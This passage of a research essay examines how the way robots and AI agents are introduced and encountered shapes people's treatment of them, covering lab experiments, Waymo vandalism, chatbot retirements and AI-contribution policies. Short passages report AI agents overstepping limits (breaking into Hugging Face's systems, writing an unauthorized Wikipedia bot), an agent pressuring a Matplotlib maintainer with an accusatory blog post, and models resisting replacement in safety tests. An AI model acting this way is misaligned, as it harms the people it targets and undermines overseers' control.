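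The researchers recorded no change in the law or public opinion about robots for these households. A Roomba remained an ordinary appliance throughout the six months. The trials can therefore show how quickly people settle into a routine under existing rules, but not whether they would settle into a different one if the law protected the machine or most of their neighbours began to think it deserved protection.

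## Experiments: how the way an agent is introduced changes its treatment

In most of the long-term trials, everyone met the machine in much the same way, so the results can't show whether a different introduction would have changed how people treated it. Experimenters can randomly assign people to different introductions, which rules out a lasting fondness for gadgets as the explanation for any difference in treatment between the groups.

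The experiments show that an introduction can change within minutes how individuals treat a machine, and that the change may last up to three weeks. They cannot show whether a society's first response to robots or chatbots lasts for decades, because none ran nearly that long, and the participants mostly dealt with a machine alone and did not influence one another.

### A name and a story

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, with a mallet. Participants first watched the toy, which moved for half of them and lay still for the others. About a third then read that the toy was called Frank, was friendly and easily distracted, and liked the colour red. Another third read about a nameless "object" that had got out of the building the week before and had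 behaved oddly since, and the rest read nothing.

People hesitated for an average of 3.5 seconds when they had read no story, 5.4 seconds after reading about Frank and 6.1 seconds after reading about the object. The name does not seem to have mattered much, since people hesitated at least as long after the story without one.

The evidence that either story had an effect is weak. If the stories made no difference, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would occur by chance a little less than 5 percent of the time. Counting differences in either direction raises the figure to 9 percent, which most researchers would not call significant.

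The story had a much clearer effect when the toy lay still. People hesitated for an average of 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 without one. When the toy moved, the averages were 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, a difference that chance could easily explain. Darling and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data, but the difference for the still toy remains significant after correcting for four comparisons. They suggest that the stories may have led people to expect more than the moving toy could do, a disappointment similar to that of the families who borrowed Pleo.

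People might also have hesitated because they were puzzled that someone would introduce Frank so warmly and then hand them a mallet. Darling and colleagues think empathy was at least partly responsible. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about compassion for others hesitated for 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 for the rest. However, participants filled in the questionnaire after being asked to strike. Darling and colleagues assume it measures a stable trait, but having just struggled to hit a toy might have led people to describe themselves as more compassionate.

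### What users hear about a chatbot

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) tested whether describing a chatbot's motives changes how people experience it. As MIT News describes the design, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about 30 minutes to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, one group read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. About half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, a large language model, and the rest used ELIZA, a much older kind of program that follows simple rules.

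People who perceived the chatbot as caring also found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. But the researchers could only randomly assign the descriptions, not whether people believed them, so those who thought the chatbot cared may have been more trusting to begin with. Stronger evidence comes from Scientific American's report that most people in each of the three groups had the kind of experience their description had led them to expect.

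The descriptions also affected what GPT-3 wrote. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who thought the AI was caring became more positive towards it, and its replies then became more positive too. People who thought it was manipulative became more negative, and so did its replies. This did not happen with ELIZA, whose rules take little account of tone. A language model continues the text it receives, so a warm message tends to produce a warm reply. Users of GPT-3 therefore helped produce the evidence that seemed to confirm what they had read. This is a small example of self-fulfilling expectations, which Pierson lists among the conditions for lock-in.

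Whether such a loop makes an early difference last depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose the caring description makes a user's first message 10 points warmer on some scale. If the chatbot returns 90 percent of the extra warmth and the user then returns 90 percent of the chatbot's, the user's next message is 8.1 points warmer than it would have been without the description. After five exchanges the difference is 3.5 points, so the loop slows the fading but doesn't prevent it. If each side instead returns 110 percent, the difference grows to about 26 points after five exchanges.

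Pataranutaporn's account seems closer to the second case, at least over half an hour. But if a chatbot has no memory of earlier conversations, only the user could carry the effect into the next one. A chatbot that remembers its users might preserve the effect of a good or bad start for much longer.

### Autonomy and sentience

Companies can present an agent as able to act on its own, as able to feel, or as both. The Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to new kinds of beings, has tried to separate the effects of these two descriptions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 2,702 American adults read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion.

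In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, and stopped its calculations to read about wind. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards. Other participants read that Corion could not turn itself on or could not feel anything. The last two experiments used all four combinations of these descriptions. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

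Participants answered questions about moral consideration for AI in general, such as whether robots and AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. Any effect had therefore spread from one imaginary system to the whole category. Pauketat and colleagues compare this to how people form a view of a whole human group from meeting one member.

In the largest experiment, with 1,451 participants, describing Corion as sentient raised support for treating AIs well by about 0.28 standard deviations, and describing it as autonomous raised support by about 0.24. An effect of 0.28 means that the average person who read that Corion was sentient would support good treatment more strongly than about 61 percent of those who read that it could not feel. People who read both descriptions were no more sympathetic than people who read only one.

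Describing Corion as autonomous also made people see AI as more harmful, by about 0.1 standard deviations in the largest experiment. A firm that advertises its agent's independence might therefore make people slightly more sympathetic to the agent but also slightly more afraid of it.

Pauketat and colleagues report much larger average effects across all their measures, 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages include how much mind participants saw in Corion, which changed greatly. That is unsurprising because participants had just read a list of Corion's mental capacities. The smaller figures are the better guide to whether an introduction changes moral consideration.

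Running similar experiments four times also showed which results were reliable. Both descriptions raised moral consideration in every experiment that used them, although on one of the two measures the effect sometimes fell just short of significance. Describing AI as sentient increased support for banning advanced AI in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. Describing it as autonomous never had a clear effect on support for bans.

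Pauketat and colleagues suggest the third result may have differed because ChatGPT had been released by then, or because they had labelled autonomy and sentience separately. If ChatGPT was the reason, the same introduction can have opposite effects a year or two apart, and an experiment from one year does not reliably predict how legislators or voters will respond in another.

### A robot that asks for something

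How a machine is introduced may matter less than what it does later. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Participants planned a week of activities with Nao and played a question game, while a hidden experimenter chose its replies from a script. With some participants, Nao joked and talked about itself, claiming for instance to have eaten a pizza as big as it was, while with the others it politely recorded their answers and moved on.

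The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the sessions, Nao begged them not to and said it was scared.

Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points, but with groups this small the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 42 points. Whether Nao had been chatty or businesslike in the ten minutes of conversation before the plea made no significant difference to people's choice.

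The earlier conversation did affect people in other ways. They liked the chatty robot more, and this was associated with more stress after the decision. Among those who heard the plea and switched Nao off anyway, people who had met the businesslike version waited 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who had met the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the emotional plea conflicted with people's impression of a robot that only did its task. A few very slow participants may account for much of the gap, since waiting times in the businesslike group varied widely.

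Some participants who left Nao on said that they felt sorry for it or that it did not want to be switched off, but others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of pressing the wrong thing. Sympathy also does not always change what people do. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which participants gave electric shocks to a robot. They showed compassion for it, but all of them went up to the maximum voltage when the experimenter urged them on.

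Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, studied how children judge a robot that objects to how it is treated. They introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to Robovie, the kind of robot that Kanda had placed in a classroom. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but 81 percent of the children rejected the suggestion that someone was controlling it. Robovie showed each child an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. After about 15 minutes, an experimenter interrupted the game to put Robovie in a closet. The robot protested that this was unfair and that it was afraid of the dark.

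In interviews immediately afterwards, 54 percent of the children said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet. 98 percent said it would be wrong to do this to a person, and every child thought it was fine to do it to a broom. Fewer thought Robovie should have a person's legal rights. 33 percent would let it vote, 42 percent thought it should be paid for its work, and 11 percent said a person could not sell it.

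The children's answers about selling Robovie changed when the sellers were not human. Kahn and colleagues asked them to imagine that aliens had come to an Earth inhabited only by robots like Robovie, and 63 percent thought it was wrong for the aliens to sell the robots. Part of the change may come from the wording, because the first question asked whether a person "can" sell Robovie and the second asked whether selling was "all right". A child could know that shops sell robots and still think it wrong. Even so, the answers suggest that children who accept robots as property do not necessarily see them only as property.

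All the children had the same friendly introduction and heard the same protest, so we cannot tell how much either affected their views. The 15-year-olds were less sympathetic than the younger children. Only 37 percent of them objected to the closet, compared with 57 percent of the 9-year-olds and 70 percent of the 12-year-olds. If this difference comes from growing up, a sympathetic first impression at nine may not last until fifteen, though only a study that follows the same children could show whether it does.

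### Which first impressions last

Saeki and Ueda propose a model in which people accept or reject a robot in three stages (first contact, interaction and decision), with impressions from each stage carrying over into the next. Small details can affect the first stage. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, changed the face projected onto the Furhat robot and found that the shape and size of its eyes affected how trustworthy it seemed. The model does not specify how long such impressions last, and finding out requires bringing people back for later sessions.

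*The persistence of first impressions* (2021) describes an experiment in which 49 people played a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart. Their view of its competence settled fastest, while their sense of how threatening it was fluctuated most. If the same is true of delivery robots, a town that surveys residents in the first week will learn more about whether they think the robots work than about how much they will later fear them.

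Differences in how people responded to robots that looked more and less human also persisted across the sessions. People may have kept their first impressions, or they may have responded to the robots' faces anew each time, since the faces stayed the same. Someone who found a face unsettling in the third session may have been reacting to what they saw that day. Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the robot's face after the first session for half the participants. If those participants still judged the robot by its old face, their first impression would have lasted.

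A first impression can also change within a single meeting. In *The Influence of Robot Personality on the Development of Uncanny Feelings*, Paetzel-Prusmann, Perugia and Castellano note that studies of the unease people feel about some humanlike robots have nearly always measured it at first sight, without interaction. They cite recent evidence that this unease can change considerably once people interact with the robot.

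Varying when a robot makes a mistake is a better test of whether early events matter more than later ones. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating People's Perceptions of Trust in a Robot*, observed people with a companion robot in a real house over three weeks. The robot performed its tasks correctly except on either the first or the last day, when it made errors with severe consequences. Participants then faced a staged emergency and had to decide whether to trust the robot.

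An error on the last day should do more damage if errors fade like a shock, whereas an error on the first day should do more if trust works like the Pólya urn. Rossi and colleagues found that the loss of trust was related to the timing of the error and concluded that trust depends on the picture of the robot that people form at the start, which favours the urn model. They called the study exploratory, so the result is promising but needs to be tested again. The study also concerns whether people rely on a robot, and someone can stop relying on a machine without caring any less about how others treat it.

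### From individuals to groups

Participants in most of these experiments received a single introduction and could not compare it with anyone else's. Outside the laboratory, a company may call its chatbot caring while a newspaper calls it manipulative. If some people hear one description and some the other, the effects may largely cancel out in average opinion, even if each person's first impression lasts. For an introduction to affect a whole society, most people would have to receive a similar one and pass it on to those who came later.

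An experiment on a different subject shows how researchers could study whether early reception shapes later treatment. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961), in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition Through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture*, asked small groups in a dark room to estimate how far a point of light moved. The light was still, but a fixed light in the dark appears to drift. Some members were actors who gave estimates several times larger than normal. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the members one at a time, until nobody who remained had ever met an actor. The newcomers' estimates stayed above normal for about four or five further rounds of replacement, then returned to the usual level.

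An arbitrary first view therefore persisted after the people who introduced it had left, but it eventually faded. Estimates of the light could return to normal because human eyesight produces a similar illusion in everyone. Judgements about what a chatbot is owed may have no such shared starting point, so an early view might last longer. Researchers could adapt the design by having actors apologize to a robot before switching it off, replacing the actors one by one with newcomers, and counting how many rounds pass before the newcomers stop apologizing.

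## Observation of systems in use: attacks, attachment and exclusion

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns people to a friendly or hostile introduction to an artificial agent. People meet a driverless taxi at a junction or open a chatbot that a friend recommended, and we learn what happened only if somebody reports it. These reports involve higher stakes and much longer periods than the experiments. But journalists write about a smashed windscreen and not about the thousands of pedestrians who walk past the car, so we can rarely tell from the reports how common a response is.

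### hitchBOT and a shopping centre in Osaka

hitchBOT was a child-sized robot with a bucket for a body and foam noodles for limbs. Frauke Zeller and David Harris Smith, two researchers in Canada, built it in 2013 to explore how people interact with technology, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *hitchBOT*. It could not walk, so strangers had to pick it up, drive it onwards and charge it. WGBH (2015) reports that its makers wanted to start a discussion about trust and safety.

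In 2014 hitchBOT crossed Canada in 26 days, and it later travelled around Germany and the Netherlands. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hitchhiking robot's cross-country trip in US ends in Philly* (2015) reports that its American tour began in Massachusetts on 17 July 2015 and lasted about two weeks. On 1 August its makers received a photograph from Philadelphia of the wrecked robot. The Independent reported that the makers did not know who had destroyed it or why.

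hitchBOT could have been destroyed in Philadelphia even if almost everyone it met was kind, because one person could end a trip that depended on many helpers. If one stranger in a thousand would wreck an unguarded robot, and hitchBOT met 50 strangers a day, its chance of lasting two weeks would be 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50 percent. Its destruction therefore does not show that people in Philadelphia, or Americans in general, were hostile to it.

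People in Osaka, mostly children, treated a robot more roughly. Kate Darling, who also ran the mallet experiment, describes two papers from 2015 in her IEEE Spectrum article *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. For the first, Dražen Brščić and colleagues sent a remotely operated Robovie through a shopping centre. When people blocked its way, it politely asked them to step aside, and turned round if they didn't move. Children blocked it on purpose, insulted it (one called it an idiot eight times) and sometimes kicked or punched it. They did this mainly in groups with no adult nearby.

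The team used these observations to program the robot to escape. It estimated its risk from how long an encounter had lasted, how many people were around and whether any of them were taller than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, it headed for a crowd or a tall person. The method relies on children behaving better when an adult can see them. The children presumably knew that adults would disapprove, so this perceived norm could restrain them even where their own attitude to the robot did not.

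For the second paper, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 of the children who had attacked the robot, aged five to nine. Seventy-four percent described it as humanlike and 13 percent as machine-like, and half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. Many had been curious about how it would react, or had enjoyed themselves.

Adults became more sympathetic to AIs after reading that Corion, a fictional assistant, could feel, but the interviews in Osaka show that believing a machine can suffer does not always protect it. A robot may even be more fun to hit than other objects because it reacts. However, Nomura's team interviewed only children who had attacked the robot. Children who walked past may have found it just as humanlike and left it alone for that reason.

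### Driverless cars from Arizona to Denver

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began testing self-driving vans in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017, with an employee on board for emergencies. Over about two years, people attacked the vans at least 21 times, a police detective confirmed to KTAR News (*Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area*, 2019). The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette describes people slashing tyres, throwing rocks and trying to run the vans off the road. One man waved a revolver at a van and its driver. He told police that he despised driverless cars and mentioned a pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber had killed in nearby Tempe.

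A couple who had repeatedly forced the vans to stop explained that one had nearly hit their ten-year-old son. They also resented that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of a test. Europeans made much the same complaint when GM soya arrived in unlabelled food.

Opposition became more organized in San Francisco. In 2023, while California was deciding whether to let driverless taxis run around the clock, the group Safe Street Rebel began disabling the cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The group believes such cars draw investment away from public transport, according to Gazetteer SF. That autumn, a taxi from Waymo's rival Cruise ran over and dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had already struck. Cruise lost its permits after allegedly misleading regulators about how serious the crash was, KQED reports. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*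 (Mollman, 2024) describes how a crowd destroyed one of the remaining company's cars a few months later.

In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people smashed the windows of a row of parked Waymo robotaxis, painted slogans on them and set them on fire (Time, 2025). At least five cars burned, according to heise online's *Vandalism*, which also quotes the company's view that the cars were there by chance. Fortune (2025) left open whether the protesters had chosen them deliberately. 404 Media (2025) suggests they may have done so because the cars constantly film their surroundings and police had begun to see them as a source of surveillance footage.

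A few people account for many of the recent incidents. KQED reported that prosecutors charged one person with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymos in San Francisco in 2024. Prosecutors there also charged a man over four attacks in the summer of 2025, and the San Francisco District Attorney alleges that in one of them he stamped on the windscreen of a car with a passenger inside. Police in Denver suspect a single man of at least 30 eggings since Waymo opened there in September 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. These three suspects are linked to at least 51 incidents, so a rising count of attacks does not necessarily mean that more people are hostile.

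People who explained their attacks mostly objected to what companies were doing. They feared for their children, did not want to be test subjects, or wanted better buses. The Denver suspect may have a commercial motive, since Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that his car belongs to a firm that leases vehicles to a rival ride-hailing company. Peaceful critics raise similar complaints. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analysed written responses and found 52 sentences about traffic, including driverless cars that stall or block ambulances, and 17 that called for public transport or fewer cars. Most respondents had encountered driverless cars only while sharing the road with them.

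Someone who slashes a Waymo's tyres to hurt Google, or to keep a street safe, may have no view on how people ought to treat the car itself. The children in Osaka wanted to see the robot react, but few adult attackers seem to want that. One possible exception is a man who shouted at a Waymo's roof sensor while tearing the car apart in East Hollywood in 2026, but International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* reports no explanation from the police or the company.

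Officials treat the attacks as damage to property. In May 2026 two people battered a Waymo in San Francisco for about ten minutes while a passenger was trapped inside. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that police recorded the attack as malicious mischief, and that they could not seek a warrant for the car's footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges. In Denver, the argument was also about the owner's losses. Prosecutors doubted that the eggings were a crime because they had caused no damage, and Waymo replied that it had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning.

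### Encounters that nobody reports

According to Fortune, Waymo had provided more than 10 million paid rides by about the end of May 2025, days before the fires in Los Angeles. Very few of those rides were reported in the news.

The figures for Chandler allow a rough estimate of the attack rate. By the start of 2019 Waymo's vans were driving just over 25,000 miles a day in Arizona. Two years at that pace would come to about 18 million miles, or one known attack for every 870,000 miles. The vans probably drove less at the start, so attacks were probably more frequent than this.

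Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Only one looked deliberate, in what was probably more than 100 million miles of driving. This does not show that hostility has fallen since Chandler, because slashed tyres and thrown eggs would not be counted among serious crashes.

Some attacks also go unrecorded. Waymo's employees in Chandler told police that the company preferred not to prosecute, and officers noted that it was often unwilling to hand over video. Waymo denied that it was trying to avoid bad publicity. Police records therefore probably understate the number of attacks, even though news coverage exaggerates how hostile the average person is.

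Coverage can also create a false novelty effect. Suppose people attack ten driverless cars in a city every month. Newspapers report nine of the attacks at first, when the cars are new, but only three two years later. Readers would see reported attacks fall by two-thirds even though the actual number had stayed the same.

Growth in the number of cars has the opposite effect. Waymo now drives about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf, roughly 23 times its weekly mileage in Arizona at the start of 2019. If the rate of attacks per mile had stayed the same, there would be about 23 times as many attacks.

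Waymo could answer much of this, since its cars carry cameras. If it published the number of attacks per million miles for each month since it arrived in each city, a novelty effect would appear as a decline after each arrival. A city where one man commits most of the attacks would need to be analysed separately, because the drop in attacks after his arrest would look like the public getting used to the cars.

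### ELIZA, LaMDA and funerals for robot dogs

Stories of attachment to machines are also biased towards striking cases. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

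The secretary's request for privacy may have had more to do with Weizenbaum than with any belief that ELIZA understood her, though writers on chatbots often take it as proof of that belief. When Weizenbaum suggested recording people's conversations with the program, they accused him of wanting to spy on their private thoughts. People can want privacy while writing a diary without believing that the diary understands them. Weizenbaum never counted how many people responded as his secretary did, but he was disturbed enough to write a 1976 book about work that computers should never do.

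In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that he believed LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot he had been testing, was a person. He said it wanted Google to seek its consent before experimenting on it, and that he had invited a lawyer to talk to it at its request. Google replied that its specialists had reviewed his claims and found no evidence for them. In July Google dismissed him for breaking its rules on confidential information. Most of the AI researchers who commented thought he had mistaken fluent text for a sign of feeling.

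First responses do not always last. In April 2025, less than three years after Lemoine's claim was ridiculed, the AI company Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models. The ridicule may still have made other companies slower to raise the question. Anthropic also made a much weaker claim than Lemoine, that nobody knows whether such systems have experiences.

Sony sold about 150,000 AIBO robot dogs before it ended production in 2006, and it stopped repairing them in 2014. A firm of former Sony engineers took over the repairs but struggled to find parts. From 2015 the firm arranged funerals for AIBOs at a Buddhist temple in Isumi, near Tokyo, where a priest chanted sutras over rows of dogs whose owners had given them up. The engineers then used their parts to repair other AIBOs. By 2018 the temple had held services for about 800 of the dogs.

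That is roughly half of 1 percent of the dogs Sony sold. Many of the others presumably ended up in cupboards, where no one photographed them. Japanese temples have long held memorial services for dolls and worn-out needles, so mourners could fit AIBO into an existing custom without needing a new idea of what a robot is. They could also grieve for a dog and still donate it for parts. Like many of the children in the closet experiment, they did not treat the robot only as property.

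### Chatbots that companies changed or withdrew

In February 2023 Luka, the maker of Replika, stopped the chatbot from engaging in erotic role play. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop using the data of people in Italy. Many users found their companions suddenly cold. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how users reacted to an update of the companion chatbot Replika. Users tended to feel that their companion was no longer the same individual. Those who felt this more strongly tended to mourn more and to value the new version less relative to the old one. In further studies, users of companion chatbots reported feeling closer to the chatbot than to their best human friend.

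Some of the evidence comes from an online forum, where upset users are more likely to post than contented ones. Experiments by the same team supported the link between a break in identity and a sense of loss, so the pattern isn't only a product of who posts. But because Luka reversed its decision for existing users within two months, we can't tell from the episode whether their grief would have faded.

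OpenAI faced a similar protest in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o and other older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In February 2026 it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again, after about two weeks' notice, and did not reverse the decision despite petitions. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, which would be 500,000 people in a service with 500 million daily users.

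The first concession therefore did not stop OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o again six months later, when it had stronger reasons to do so. Families had sued over suicides in which they said the model had played a part, and critics thought it flattered people and encouraged their delusions. The number of people who wanted to keep it had also fallen, or at least OpenAI could now cite a small number.

Most protesters described what they had lost, though some argued that the model deserved protection for its own sake. Attachment based on the user's own loss can conflict with moral consideration for the system. For example, a user may want a companion never to change, even though this might be bad for the companion, if anything can be good or bad for it.

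In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model had about the development of future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences. But when it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users, and it later set up a newsletter for the model's essays because the model had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections.

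These are probably the closest thing yet to the small early concessions that Bostrom and Shulman recommend. They require little of Anthropic, which can withdraw them, so we cannot yet learn from them whether such precedents last. Anthropic's other reasons were that users miss old models, researchers want to study them, and some models had misbehaved in safety tests when they faced replacement. If these benefits explain the policy, the policy is likely to end when the benefits do. The interviews are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's training influences what a model writes about its retirement.

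### Communities that admit, label or bar AI agents

Volunteer projects have had to decide whether to accept work from AI. The rules differ widely among Gentoo and Fedora, which are both versions of the Linux operating system; LLVM, a set of tools that turn programmers' code into working software; Wikipedia; and Agents4Science, a conference that researchers set up to test AI systems as authors and reviewers.

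| Community | What AI may do | What a human must do |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, since 2024 | Nothing | Produce the work without AI language tools |
| Fedora, since October 2025 | Help with contributions | Answer for the work and disclose substantial AI help |
| Linux kernel, by 2026 | Help with code, under a label that names the tool | Review the code and sign for it |
| LLVM, since January 2026 | Help with code | Read the work first and approve what an agent posts |
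| English Wikipedia, since March 2026 | Suggest copy-edits and help with translation | Write the articles and check any suggestions |
| Agents4Science, October 2025 | Be the first author of a paper | Disclose the human contribution |

An AI agent may write code for the Linux kernel but cannot sign for it, because signing certifies that the signer has the right to submit the code. The agent can therefore do a member's work without taking on a member's duties. Similarly, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has held since 2023 that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy.

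Many of the rules are a response to the time people spend checking bad work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports in 2025 were real, and many seemed to come from chatbots. Yet a few months earlier he had praised a researcher who used AI tools to find dozens of genuine bugs. He objected to reports that wasted volunteers' time, whether a person or an AI had written them.

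If the rules exist because agents' mistakes take too much effort to catch, communities should relax them once agents make fewer mistakes or checking becomes easier. A ban that remained after such a change would be evidence of lock-in. Gentoo's ban may be a useful test, although the project also cited copyright and ethical objections to AI, which better code would not resolve.

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project had reserved that task for human beginners. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and speculated about his insecurities. Shambaugh replied to the agent that people and AI agents were still developing norms for dealing with each other and that he would be patient with it. He also asked whoever was running it to contact him. The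 agent posted an apology, and its owner later came forward anonymously and admitted to supervising it very little.

Shambaugh treated the agent partly as a badly behaved newcomer and partly as somebody's unsupervised software. The blog post's language of exclusion does not show that the agent minded being excluded, since language models are trained on many complaints of this kind. The case became news because of the post. Maintainers reject many other AI contributions, and usually nothing further happens.

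Wikipedia had a similar dispute the following month. Editors blocked an AI agent that had been writing articles without the approval Wikipedia requires for automated accounts, and the agent published complaints about its treatment. The approval rule is far older than chatbots, so editors could treat the agent as an unauthorized bot without deciding what else it might be.

Actors have a more direct interest in keeping machines out. In September 2025 the creator of Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated performer, said that talent agencies were interested in representing it. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, said that Tilly Norwood was a character, not an actor, and that the software behind it had been trained on performers' work without permission or pay. Better technology would worry the union's members more, so this exclusion is unlikely to fade as agents improve.

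### Agents that entered real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during misconfigured tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

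News agencies often described the agents as the culprits, as in AFP's headline "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report". Officials investigated the companies. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. Reuters later confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part. After a robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in 1979, a jury had likewise held the robot's manufacturer responsible.

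The restrictions that followed also targeted what companies do. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause most work in which its most capable models use tools. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. These measures limit what agents can do but do not address their legal status.

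Public opinion is harder to trace. A pollster would have to repeat a question from before July, and the answers would still reflect the pauses, the inquiries and the White House agreement as well as the break-ins, because all of these came within about eleven weeks. Hopkins's research on immigration suggests that the effect would be largest where people were also seeing machines arrive on their own streets. Denver would be a natural place to look, since Waymo opened there in September, during this coverage. So far, though, the best-documented hostility in Denver is one man's egg-throwing.

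## Surveys: how opinion about AI has moved since 2021

Smashed taxis and petitions for a retired chatbot reflect the views of small numbers of people. To find out whether the wider public has changed its mind, researchers must ask similar samples the same questions over several years. The Sentience Institute has done this in the United States with its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Much of the survey concerns sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences.

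The institute surveyed 1,232 adults in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023 and 1,099 in late 2024, and weighted the answers to match the census. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions another wave in 2025, but the trends the institute published in February 2026 end in 2024. They span the release of ChatGPT but predate the protests over GPT-4o and the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Before and after ChatGPT

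ChatGPT was released in November 2022, between the first two waves, so comparing them is a rough test of whether an abrupt introduction changes attitudes. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 measures across the two waves and found significant changes in only nine. Americans felt more threatened by AI, saw more mind in existing systems, thought sentient AI more likely within a century, and expressed more moral concern for animal-like companion robots.

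A survey of this size has a margin of error of about 3 points and can easily miss small changes, especially after researchers correct for making 93 comparisons at once. But a 20-point jump in hostility, like the one in the delivery robot example, would have been obvious.

Belief that sentient AI already exists has not spread along with chatbots. About one in five Americans held it in 2023 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*). In late 2024, 17 percent did, a difference that chance could explain. Another 38 percent were unsure in 2024, so opinion could still shift considerably.

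In 2023, 71 percent of respondents agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, but only 38 percent supported legal rights for them. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) cites another 2023 result, that 85 percent thought AIs should remain subservient to humans. Many respondents must therefore have wanted sentient AIs to be both respected and subservient.

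### Conflicting figures for a ban

AIMS also asks whether people support a global ban on developing sentience in AI. Published figures for this question differ by as much as 13 points.

| Sample | Date | Support for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Late 2021 | 58 percent |
| AIMS | Spring 2023 | 62 percent |
| AIMS supplement | Summer 2023 | 69 or 70 percent |
| AIMS | Late 2024 | 66 percent |
| Online panel | Late 2024 | 57 percent |

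Anthis and colleagues give the supplement's figure as 69.5 percent, which *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* rounds to 70. A figure of 79 percent also circulates, but it matches none of these results and should not be relied on unless its wording and date are known.

The supplement doesn't belong in the trend, whatever the reason it found so much more support than the main survey did a few weeks earlier. One possible reason is that the Sentience Institute designed the supplement around AI safety, risk and regulation, and people who have just answered questions about the dangers of AI may be readier to ban it. The news may also have mattered. At the end of May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction.

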